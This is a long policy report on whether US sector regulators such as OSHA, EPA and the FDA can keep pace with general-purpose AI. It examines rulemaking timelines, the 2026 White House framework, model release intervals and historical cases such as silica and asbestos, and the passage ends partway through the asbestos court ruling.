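# Can existing sector regulators keep up with general-purpose AI?

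## The question, the three designs and how a US rule is made

Sector regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means leaving AI to the public bodies that already oversee particular fields. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees cars, and several agencies supervise banks. Each has power over its field, whatever technology a company uses. The US and UK governments have preferred this arrangement for AI.

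General-purpose AI strains sector regulation. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The company that builds a model is its developer; a hospital or bank that uses the model in a service is a deployer. Sector regulators know the deployers in their own field, but developers sell to every field and release new models every few weeks. Judging whether regulators can keep up requires establishing, for each hazard, when people knew of it, when the authority started work, when a binding measure took effect and what later changed or undid that measure. It also requires establishing which body, if any, had power over the developer.

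### Three designs

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that a hospital uses to summarize patients' notes and suggest doses, an employer uses to rank job applications, and a bank uses to explain to customers why it turned down a loan. One night the developer replaces it with a new version that is worse at reading text by people who write English as a second language. The next day, the hospital's summaries leave out symptoms, some good applicants drop down the employer's list, and the bank sends out explanations that do not match the files.

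With existing sector regulators in charge, the FDA could examine the hospital's software if it counts as a medical device, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could examine the hiring, and bank supervisors could examine the bank. Their officials can recognize a dangerous dose or an unlawful loan refusal. But each agency would have to discover the flaw separately, and none has obvious authority over the developer, which doesn't sell medical devices, make the hiring decisions or issue the loans.

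A horizontal regulator or law covers AI in every field where people use it. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. A single office would receive all three complaints, so it could see that they share a cause and go straight to the developer. But it would need to understand dosing, hiring and credit, and any delay in that office would hold up all three fields.

In a hybrid design, a central office handles the models and sector regulators handle their uses. The central office would test the new version, and the FDA would still judge the hospital's product. The difficulty is dividing responsibility between them. If the hospital gave the model careless instructions and the model was also weak on such text, each office would have a reason to wait for the other to act.

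Congress has not chosen any of these designs by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that no federal law established broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI, which leaves the sector agencies in charge by default.

### What the White House asked Congress for in March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a short list of legislative recommendations in seven parts, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fifth part states that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The White House would instead have Congress rely on existing regulators with expertise in their subjects and on industry-led standards. In health care, that points to the FDA and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) observe in *White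 House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

The document has no legal force. It makes recommendations to Congress and gives no orders to agencies. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes it as a non-binding list with no directives for the executive branch.

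The orders to agencies that some accounts describe come from an earlier document, Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, President Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Secretary got 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to make states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to them. Two White House advisers had to draft the recommendations that came out in March. Nearly all of this concerns preemption, the overriding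 of state law by federal law. The order does not require the FDA, a bank supervisor or a workplace agency to write a rule on AI.

Even these orders ran late. The Commerce Department's evaluation was due on March 11 but had not appeared by March 27, according to Crossan and colleagues. The FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes it.

In its March recommendations, the White House opposes a new federal body and asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. National security agencies would get enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and would plan for the risks in consultation with developers. The recommendations do not mention any power for these agencies to refuse approval or compel developers to act. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* interprets the document as favoring a larger federal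 role, whereas CSET suspects that the administration would like Congress to bar the states and then decline to act itself. Both readings can be right, since the federal government can block state rules and make few of its own.

### How a US rule is made

A sector regulator that wants to impose a new general duty normally has to write a rule, and a valid rule binds people and courts as a statute does. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, updated in July 2026, describes this as the default procedure for creating, amending or repealing a rule.

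A US agency has only the powers that Congress gave it by statute, and it must cite them in both the proposed and the final rule. Most of the relevant statutes are older than general-purpose AI and refer to devices, employers or banks.

Next comes the first public notice. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists two common forms: an entry in the Unified Agenda, a government-wide list of planned rules due every spring and fall, or an "advance notice" that invites the public to help shape a draft. Rule time is the time from this first public step to the final rule. The time from proposal to final rule is shorter because it leaves out the preparation. The first step has lately become harder for outsiders to see. According to *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, the Spring 2025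 agenda came out months late and the next two editions had not come out by mid-2026.

For a significant rule, the agency then estimates costs and benefits and weighs alternatives. If the rule requires companies to report information, as a rule on AI developers probably would, the agency also needs separate approval to collect it. The draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules. OIRA checks the analysis, circulates the draft to other agencies and checks whether it fits the President's policy. The review is limited to 90 days, with one possible extension of 30, according to *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Independent agencies, whose leaders traditionally had more distance from the President, were exempt from this review until an executive order ended the exemption in February 2025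 (Federal Register, 2025).

The agency publishes its proposal only at this point, with the text, the reasons and the legal authority. Comment periods generally last 30 to 60 days, and complex rules may get 180 or more. The agency has to respond to the major criticisms and base its decision on the record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on a count of votes. If important new evidence arrives, it may have to publish a revised proposal and take comments again. This is awkward for AI, because the models an agency studied for its proposal may be off the market by the time it reads the comments.

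The final draft goes back to OIRA for another review. A rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule, one with large economic effects. The longer wait gives Congress time to strike the rule down. If Congress does so, the agency cannot reissue the rule in the same form without Congress's approval. The 2013 guide counted one rule that Congress had overturned since 1996. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, now counts 42 in its *Congressional Review Act* (2026).

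Anyone harmed by a rule can usually sue. A court may strike down a rule that is arbitrary, goes beyond the statute, violates the Constitution or was adopted by the wrong procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains that plaintiffs can challenge whether the agency complied with notice and comment. Courts can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. A rule becomes law on its effective date, but companies may not have to meet it until a later compliance date.

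A major rule takes 300 days if it uses the full 90 days in each of its two White House reviews, 60 days for comments and 60 days of waiting at the end. OIRA can finish its reviews sooner, so this isn't a strict minimum, but it leaves out the time for drafting, economic analysis, reading comments and lawsuits. Those can add years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has averaged more than seven years per standard.

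Agencies can sometimes act faster. With "good cause", such as an emergency, an agency can skip the proposal and put a rule into force at once, often as an interim rule that it may revise after comments. GAO found that agencies claimed good cause for 70 of the 462 major rules they issued between January 2021 and January 2025. They cited an emergency for 31 of the 70, and all but three of those concerned COVID-19. An agency can also publish guidance, its view of how existing law applies. Guidance needs no comment period, but it is not binding like a rule, and the next administration can withdraw it just as quickly.

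Undoing a rule has become easier than making one. Since October 2025 OIRA has aimed to review most deregulatory actions within 28 days and has encouraged agencies to skip notice and comment when they conclude that an old rule is unlawful, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). President Trump also requires agencies to remove ten rules for each new one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 regulatory ones in the first half of 2026. An agency that wanted to write an AI rule today would be going against this trend.

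### How fast is fast enough

Scholars of law and technology call the mismatch between technical and legal change the pacing problem. They worry that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts slow down. The phrase is closely associated with Gary Marchant, a law professor who with colleagues edited a 2011 book on the growing gap between emerging technologies and their oversight. In 1980 David Collingridge had described a related problem, in which a technology is easy to steer while it is young but nobody yet knows its harms, and by the time the harms are clear it is hard to change. Lyria Bennett Moses, another legal scholar, argued in 2007 that it is too simple to say that law lags behind technology. She pointed out that a new technology may call for special rules, but it may also leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make the old rule too broad or too narrow,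 or make it pointless. Her distinction matters for sector regulators because uncertainty about how a rule applies needs only guidance, which takes much less time to issue than a new rule.

Three intervals can be used to judge whether a regulator is too slow. The release interval is the time between one major model's release and the next. The spread interval is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, including in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The warning interval is the time between the first warning of a hazard and the harm.

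The release interval is the easiest to measure. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, GPT-5.4 on March 5 and GPT-5.5 on April 23, or about one model every six weeks. Anthropic took about ten weeks between versions of its Claude Opus model over the same months. The pace had not slowed by November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies together. At its winter pace, OpenAI would release six or seven models during the 300 days above.

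Successive models also improve a good deal. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. GPT-5 stood at 150 on it in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 at 158 the following April. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Scores on single tests can rise much faster. A September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, found that the models' scores on a visual reasoning test using photos of IKEA furniture assembly had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

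An agency should not treat these numbers as a measure of hazard in its own field. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two newer models at the top of the index. A hospital regulator would learn more from how a model handles patients' notes than from how it reads photos of furniture.

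Estimates of the spread interval range from about three months to ten. Epoch AI put the average lag behind the best closed models at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI institute had put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on tests with public ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Even ten months is no more than the 300 days of the imaginary rule. Once people have downloaded a model, a regulator cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards.

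No general figure exists for the warning interval, but one recent test shows how short it can be. Firefox is an open-source browser, so a security fix can appear in its public code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that in researchers' tests GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The published fix is in effect the warning, and the attack can be ready before the update is. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, pointed to Epoch data in which cyber incidents appear to have stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so a short warning interval has not yet led to a wave of harm. With biased hiring, the harm often comes before the warning, and someone notices it later in the results.

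A rule that requires a result does not have to be updated for each new model. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, and it applies in the same way whether they use a recruiter, a scoring formula or a chatbot. The ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, in wording from 1938, also works this way. The President relied on it in Executive Order 14365 when he asked the FTC for a policy statement on AI models instead of a new rule. The success of such laws depends on whether the agency can detect violations and enforce the law, and hardly at all on the time between model releases.

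That is a good answer for harms that are common enough to count. An agency can compare hiring rates before and after a model update. It cannot do the same for a rare disaster, such as an attack on a water system, because the rule should prevent even the first one. For those harms, regulators have to set requirements for testing or for the models themselves, and those do go out of date. A duty framed as an outcome also tends to fall on the deployer. The employer in the example above would be responsible for its rankings, but only the developer could repair the model.

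## Workplace hazards: how long OSHA takes to write a standard

OSHA, the Labor Department agency responsible for safety in most US workplaces, is the sector regulator for employers that use AI systems in warehouses, factories and offices. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places duties on employers, so OSHA can regulate a company that uses a general-purpose model, but it has power over the model's developer only as the employer of its own staff. The time OSHA takes to write rules is unusually well documented because members of Congress asked GAO to measure it.

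### Fifty-eight standards in thirty years

OSHA calls its safety rules standards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 standards that OSHA considered significant and finalized between 1981 and 2010. GAO measured the time for each standard from the date OSHA first announced in the Federal Register that it was working on it. If there was no such announcement, GAO used the date the standard first appeared on the government's agenda of planned rules.

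The 58 standards took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months. About 54 of those months passed before the public could comment on a proposal, and the other 39 fell between the proposal and the final rule. The slowest standard, on scaffolds at construction sites, began in July 1977, reached the proposal stage in November 1986 and became final in August 1996.

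| Decade | Standards finalized | Months from start to final rule | Months from proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |

OSHA finalized the remaining standard in 2010. GAO could not explain why standards took so long in the 1990s, and it found no steady trend in speed. But OSHA finalized fewer than half as many standards in the 2000s as in either earlier decade.

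These averages understate how long OSHA takes, because GAO could time only the standards that OSHA finished. In 2012 the staff had been working on silica dust since 1997, on the metal beryllium since 2000 and on walking surfaces since 2003, and the averages include none of this work. OSHA used to be faster. Silverstein (2012), in *Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH*, told a Senate committee that OSHA's early standards on asbestos, coke ovens, arsenic, cotton dust and lead each took one to four years. Silverstein, a physician, had been OSHA's policy director and had run Washington State's workplace safety program for ten years. He saw no evidence that the early standards were less protective or more costly than the later ones.

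### The average standard, counted back from December 2026

If OSHA published a final standard on AI in the workplace in December 2026 after taking exactly the average time, the first public notice of it would date from March 2019. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for a few paragraphs, and had released only a small version because it feared misuse. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to follow instructions, and few employers had any use for it.

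The proposal would date from September 2023, 39 months before the final rule. The leading models then were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and people mostly used them by typing questions into a chat window.

OSHA could not simply update the text at the end of the process. Courts throw out a rule if the proposal did not adequately foreshadow it, as the administrative law scholar Richard Pierce explains in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). The December 2026 standard would have to stay within what a reader could have expected from a proposal about GPT-4. If OSHA wanted to add duties for AI agents that act on a company's computer systems, it would probably need a second proposal and another round of comments. Even if the standard took only 15 months, the shortest time on GAO's list, OSHA would have had to start in September 2025 to finish in December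 2026. That start date is one month after OpenAI released GPT-5.

### Why a standard takes so long

OSHA spends much of the time showing that employers can comply. The Supreme Court has held that the agency's standards must be technologically and economically feasible, and lower courts have required it to show this industry by industry. Staff must find out where a hazard occurs in each industry, which controls would reduce it, what those would cost and whether the industry could stay profitable after paying for them. They or their contractors collect the evidence by visiting worksites, usually only with the employer's permission. A survey could replace some of the visits, but according to OSHA officials, designing one and getting White House approval takes at least a year.

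To write a standard for a chemical, OSHA has to study the industries that use it. General-purpose AI is used in offices, hospitals, warehouses and building sites, so a single standard on it could require OSHA to study most of the economy. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates only mines and inspects each of them at least twice a year, told GAO that its inspectors' knowledge helps it write rules. OSHA is responsible for more than eight million worksites and can inspect only a fraction of them in a year.

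Congress and several presidents have also added procedural steps since 1980. OSHA is one of three agencies that must convene a panel of small businesses before proposing a rule that would affect many of them, and officials estimated that this adds about eight months. If OSHA expects a standard to have an economic impact of more than $500 million, it must have the underlying science peer reviewed. After proposing a standard, OSHA holds public hearings before an administrative law judge, where the parties may cross-examine one another.

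These steps take time even when nobody objects to the rule. OSHA brought employers, unions and other interested parties together to negotiate its crane standard, and by Silverstein's account they agreed unanimously on a text in 2004. OSHA published the proposal in 2008 and the final rule in 2010. Nearly 500 people died in crane accidents in the six years between the agreement and the final rule.

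Courts review OSHA's standards more strictly than most other agencies' rules. The usual test is whether a rule is arbitrary or capricious, but Congress required "substantial evidence" for OSHA's standards. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene, an industrial solvent, because OSHA had not first determined that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit. OSHA has since generally quantified the risk for each health standard. Epidemiologists could do this for benzene because workers had breathed it for decades, but nobody has comparable data for a newly released AI model.

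OSHA's priorities also change. GAO learned that the Assistant Secretary who leads OSHA typically stays for about three years and tends to arrive with a new agenda, so an average standard needs the support of three leaders in turn. In the late 1990s, OSHA's leaders decided to finish a standard on ergonomics, covering injuries from lifting and repetitive movement. They assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to it instead of the usual five, along with half of the agency's economists, and several other standards had to wait.

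GAO also heard from an expert who defended the slow process, arguing that notice and comment produces better standards and makes the basis for them clear and defensible. The standards do work once they are in force. OSHA spent 12.7 years on a rule requiring employers to lock machinery off during repairs, and in its own review in 2000 it credited the rule with preventing between 29 and 79 deaths a year.

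### Deadlines and haste

Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. In the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000, for example, Congress told OSHA to make specified changes to its standard on blood-borne infections within six months. OSHA met the deadline, and the whole revision took less than three years.

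The deadline was only part of the reason. Congress had also written the main changes into the act and excused OSHA from the usual procedure, and the staff had already done some of the work. For at least three of the nine standards, a statute waived steps that the other rules had to go through. Washington State's legislature similarly ordered two workplace rules, one on hazardous medicines and one on correcting violations during appeals, and the state agency finished each in twelve months, according to Silverstein. A deadline seems to work best when legislators also settle what the rule should require. MSHA officials warned GAO that staff set other hazards aside to meet deadlines.

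OSHA wrote the fastest of the 58 standards without such help from Congress, but the standard did not survive in court. In its first two years, OSHA had taken most of its limits on airborne chemicals from older lists, and by the late 1980s many were out of date. The agency put 428 substances into a single rule rather than revise the limits one at a time. It announced the work in October 1987, published a proposal in June 1988 and issued the final rule in January 1989, lowering the limits for 212 substances. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the old limit posed a significant risk and that the new one reduced the risk as far as feasible. Labor Department officials said the ruling discouraged them from trying to combine many standards again. Twenty years later, Silverstein told senators that OSHA had not updated its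 rules for more than 400 dangerous chemicals in almost forty years.

Of the 23 health standards on GAO's list, only one other was thrown out entirely, the ergonomics rule. It went from proposal to final text in a year, and Congress overturned it in 2001. In its 2013 guide, the Office of the Federal Register counted it as the only rule Congress had overturned.

The 1989 chemical limits failed because OSHA tried to save time by giving less evidence for each substance, and the ergonomics rule failed because a new Congress opposed it. Speed alone does not explain these failures, since the needlestick revision took only 28 months and remained in force. A single OSHA standard for every use of AI at work would resemble the 1989 rule, because an employer who challenged it could demand proof of a significant risk for each use, whether in scheduling, machine control or staff monitoring.

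### Emergency standards

Congress gave OSHA a faster procedure for urgent hazards. The agency may issue an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect on publication, if it determines that workers face grave danger from a toxic substance or a new hazard and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It must then adopt a permanent standard within six months, a process that takes seven and three-quarter years on average.

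OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them, at least in part. The last concerned asbestos. OSHA estimated that lowering the exposure limit for six months would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The danger of asbestos was well known by then, but the court thought the estimate was too uncertain. It added that OSHA could achieve much of the same benefit by enforcing the limit it already had.

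After that defeat OSHA issued no emergency standard for more than 37 years, despite many petitions. One petition concerned diacetyl, a butter flavoring that had caused severe lung disease among workers in microwave popcorn factories. OSHA officials believed they could have shown grave danger, but manufacturers quickly improved ventilation and used less of it, which weakened the case that an emergency standard was necessary. AI developers could defeat an emergency standard in the same way, because they can change a model within days of a bad incident.

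MSHA has used nearly the same power more successfully than OSHA. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged any of them in court.

OSHA did not use its emergency power again until COVID-19. Unions asked for an emergency standard in spring 2020, and OSHA refused. In June 2021, under a new administration, it issued one for health care, with requirements on masks, ventilation and distancing. The agency did not finish a permanent version within six months, and that December it withdrew nearly all of the emergency standard. It stopped work on the permanent rule in January 2025.

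A second emergency standard, issued in November 2021, ordered companies with at least 100 employees to require either COVID-19 vaccination or weekly tests. A federal appeals court blocked the standard within two days. Another appeals court lifted the block in December, but the Supreme Court reinstated the block on January 13, 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. The majority reasoned that Congress had empowered OSHA to regulate work-related dangers, and that people face the virus everywhere they go. OSHA withdrew the standard two weeks later.

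Employers could use that reasoning to challenge an emergency standard on general-purpose AI. A robot that crushes a worker is clearly a workplace hazard, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice at home as well as at the office, so they could argue that OSHA has no more authority over it than over a virus.

### Silica: 41 years from first notice to final rule

Workers who cut stone, blast sand or drill concrete breathe in fine silica particles, which scar the lungs and can cause cancer. People have known of the scarring since ancient times. OSHA adopted its first limit in 1972 from an older industry list. In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace hazards, advised cutting the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air. OSHA gave public notice of a new standard the same year.

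A draft reached the small-business panel in 2003. In February 2011 OSHA sent a proposal to the White House, which is supposed to finish its review within 120 days. The proposal was still there when Silverstein testified 14 months later. Assuming an average pace from then on, he predicted a final rule in July 2015. OSHA published the proposal in September 2013 and the final rule in March 2016. The final rule set the limit that NIOSH had recommended 41 years earlier. OSHA began enforcing it at construction sites in September 2017 and in most other industries in June 2018. Industry groups sued, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in December 2017.

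Silverstein estimated that the delay led to 2,461 deaths by multiplying OSHA's preliminary estimate of 60 deaths prevented a year by 41 years. The total is rough because silica diseases take years or decades to develop, so a rule adopted in 1975 would not have prevented the full 60 deaths in 1976. The annual estimate may also be far too low. By 2016 OSHA expected the rule to prevent more than 600 deaths a year once it had its full effect, counting lung cancer and kidney disease as well as silicosis.

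The 2016 silica limit still applies. OSHA now plans to loosen or trim many of its other standards for single substances, mostly their requirements on respirators. AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026), a summary by an association of workplace health specialists, does not list silica among them. Despite the limit, workers in California have developed silicosis from cutting countertops out of engineered stone, a manufactured material with a very high silica content. Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Moves Toward Emergency Silica Restrictions for Engineered Stone* (2026) describes a state proposal to prohibit cutting any such stone with more than 1% silica. OSHA's federal standard limits the dust in the workshop but does not regulate the company that makes the slabs. A workplace regulator is in the same position when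 a hazard comes from an AI model that another company built.

Miners come under the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which had to write its own silica rule and issued it in April 2024. Enforcement was due to start in April 2025. Barab (2026) reports in *MSHA Silica Proposal* that the Trump administration postponed it for four months and then for two more, and that MSHA was still not enforcing the rule in November 2026, with a court challenge as the stated reason. MSHA's narrow field and its inspectors' knowledge did not prevent the delay. Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA and a fierce critic of the administration, cites a projection that the rule would prevent 1,000 deaths.

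On November 10, 2026, MSHA proposed revising its 2024 silica dust rule for mines. The revision would keep the exposure limit but change the requirements for monitoring dust and checking miners' health (Occupational Health & Safety, *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines*, 2026). According to Barab, it would also add a 21% margin of error, so MSHA could not cite a mine until its dust passed about 60 micrograms. Only samples taken by MSHA's own inspectors would count, and they usually visit a mine two to four times a year.

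Silica dust damages lungs the same way it did in 1974, so the limit that NIOSH recommended then was still worth adopting in 2016. People died because of the delay, but the rule was not obsolete. A rule about what AI models can do, by contrast, could be out of date by the time a regulator issues it.

### Heat: still a proposal in 2026

NIOSH first recommended a heat standard in 1972. In September 2011 a petition asked OSHA for an emergency standard, but the agency relied mainly on training and targeted inspections instead. It took its first formal step toward a permanent rule in October 2021, ten years after the petition and 49 years after the recommendation. The small-business consultation took much of 2023. In August 2024 OSHA proposed a standard that would require employers in general industry, construction, shipping and farming to make a plan for controlling heat, according to its *Heat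 Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings Rulemaking*. The hearing ended in July 2025, and the last round of comments closed in October.

J. J. Keller's *OSHA Construction Agency Rule List* (2026) reproduces the official timetable, which now schedules a supplemental proposal for December 2026 and "final action" (which can mean withdrawing the rule) for October 2027. It lists no legal deadline. If OSHA issues the rule on schedule, the rule will have taken six years from first notice and 38 months from the original proposal, close to GAO's average for that stage.

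The new proposal will probably ask less of employers. Employers had called the first version too prescriptive, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Heat Safety Rule Still Moving Forward* (2026), though the association warned its members not to assume that the rule had stalled. Barab, quoted in ISHN's *New regulatory agenda updates OSHA standards action*, considers any heat standard "highly unlikely" under the present administration because of the steps still ahead. Garza (2026), in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*, also saw a threat from Congress.

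Workers have some protection in the meantime. Seven states, including California and Washington, have adopted their own heat rules. OSHA uses the general duty clause of its statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. It also revised its national heat inspection program in April 2026 and has extended it through 2031. Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending* describes the program as OSHA's working substitute for a standard.

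OSHA could in principle use the general duty clause against a dangerous AI system now, because the clause needs no new rule. OSHA would have to prove that the industry recognized the hazard and that the employer failed to take reasonable precautions. Officials told GAO that such cases take a lot of staff time and are hard to bring when a hazard is still emerging. An employer could more plausibly claim that nobody foresaw what a new AI model would do than that nobody recognized the danger of heat.

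### How typical is OSHA?

Many legal scholars think OSHA's troubles are an extreme case of a general problem they call ossification, in which added procedure and court review have made US rulemaking so slow that agencies avoid it. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), used the word at a conference in 1990. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, set out the classic version of the argument two years later, blaming mainly the courts.

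The main attempt to test the thesis is *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They compiled every notice-and-comment rule that Interior Department agencies proposed or adopted between 1950 and 1990. If the thesis was right, rulemaking should have become harder around the mid-1970s, so they compared the years up to 1975 with the years after. They measured how many rules the agencies issued, how many proposals became final, how long that took and how often agencies used less formal documents instead.

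They found only weak and mixed evidence of ossification. The department's agencies kept issuing many rules after 1975, and the average time from proposal to final rule changed little. Most of the 2,718 final rules took less than a year from proposal, and the great majority took less than two. In 2010 the two scholars had found little sign of ossification in a sample from across the federal government covering 1983 to 2006. They accept that some rules get stuck, and give OSHA's ergonomics standard as a likely example, but object to treating such cases as typical.

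Pierce replied in the same law review, conceding that he was not a neutral observer and had long accepted the thesis. He pointed out that the Yackees counted only the time after a rule was proposed. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters had also measured the earlier stage for 90 EPA rules on toxic air emissions, and found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Yackees' results and estimated that most of the Interior Department's rules had taken six to eight years in total.

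Pierce's estimate is probably too high. He applied a ratio from difficult pollution rules to thousands of mostly routine ones, and he started from two years between proposal and final text, though most of those rules had taken less than one. OSHA's ratio is 93 months in total to 39 between proposal and final text, so at that ratio a rule that spent one year in the later stage would have taken about two years and five months in all. But Pierce was right that the Yackees had left out a long stage, the time before a rule is proposed, which in GAO's figures for OSHA is longer than the time from proposal to final text.

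His other main objection was that most rules are uncontroversial and pass quickly under any procedure. He argued that ossification affects only the most contested and expensive rules, about a hundred a year, and that nobody had measured how long a large sample of those took from beginning to end. Both sides accept that an ordinary rule moves fairly fast and that a bitterly contested one may not, but they disagree about which matters more for judging the system. In 2009, GAO looked at 16 rules from several agencies and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. That sample is small, but it suggests that OSHA is slower than most agencies, though not uniquely slow.

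Pierce also proposed judging whether agencies take too long by whether they meet the deadlines Congress sets. A 1985 study found that EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. This is compatible with GAO's finding that OSHA's nine standards with a timetable took about half as long as the rest, because a deadline can speed up an agency that still misses it. But a date in a statute is a poor predictor of when a rule will be finished.

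A binding standard on AI at work would almost certainly be contested and expensive, with technology companies, employers and unions all ready to sue. It would therefore probably move at a pace closer to OSHA's average than to the Interior Department's.

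## Asbestos: a ban overturned in court

Unlike OSHA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can stop a company from making or selling a dangerous material. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) lets it restrict or ban, in almost any industry, a chemical that poses an "unreasonable risk". EPA can regulate the manufacturer, whose role is roughly similar to that of an AI model's developer.

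EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Manufacturers used the mineral in brakes, pipes, roofing and floor tiles because it resists fire. Its fibers cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen) and a scarring disease called asbestosis. Scientists broadly agreed on this by the 1960s, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a history based partly on EPA's archives. A low estimate of US deaths from asbestos in the twentieth century is 300,000.

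### Ten years to a ban

EPA gave its first public notice on October 17, 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. It proposed a rule on January 29, 1986, and issued the final one on July 12, 1989. The rule banned almost all asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996. EPA expected it to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the counting method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

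The effort was unusually large even by the lowest estimates. Senator Max Baucus put the record at 45,000 pages in a 2009 hearing, while *30 Years Ago Today EPA Tried and Failed to Ban Asbestos* (2019), from the environmental advocacy group EWG, gives 100,000 pages and a cost of $10 million. A former head of EPA's toxics office remembered spending about $5 million.

By Rothschild's count, three episodes took up nearly seven of the ten years it took to issue the asbestos rule. From 1981 to 1983, under the Reagan administration, EPA stopped work on the rule and tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry. In 1984 it sent two draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that includes OIRA. The review was supposed to take 60 days, but the budget office held up the work for nearly two years, arguing that OSHA should handle asbestos through workplace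 limits. It relented only after Congress investigated. Hearings, nine days of cross-examination and further revision then took almost three years.

The argument about OSHA resembles the one over who should be responsible for general-purpose AI. Asbestos was a hazard in mines, factories, garages and homes, and different agencies had authority over different parts of the problem. EPA replied that no other agency could deal with the whole risk, from the mine to the scrapyard, and the court later agreed on that point.

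### What the court found missing

Manufacturers sued, and on October 18, 1991, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous and let EPA treat all types of the fiber alike, but they objected to the agency's case for a ban.

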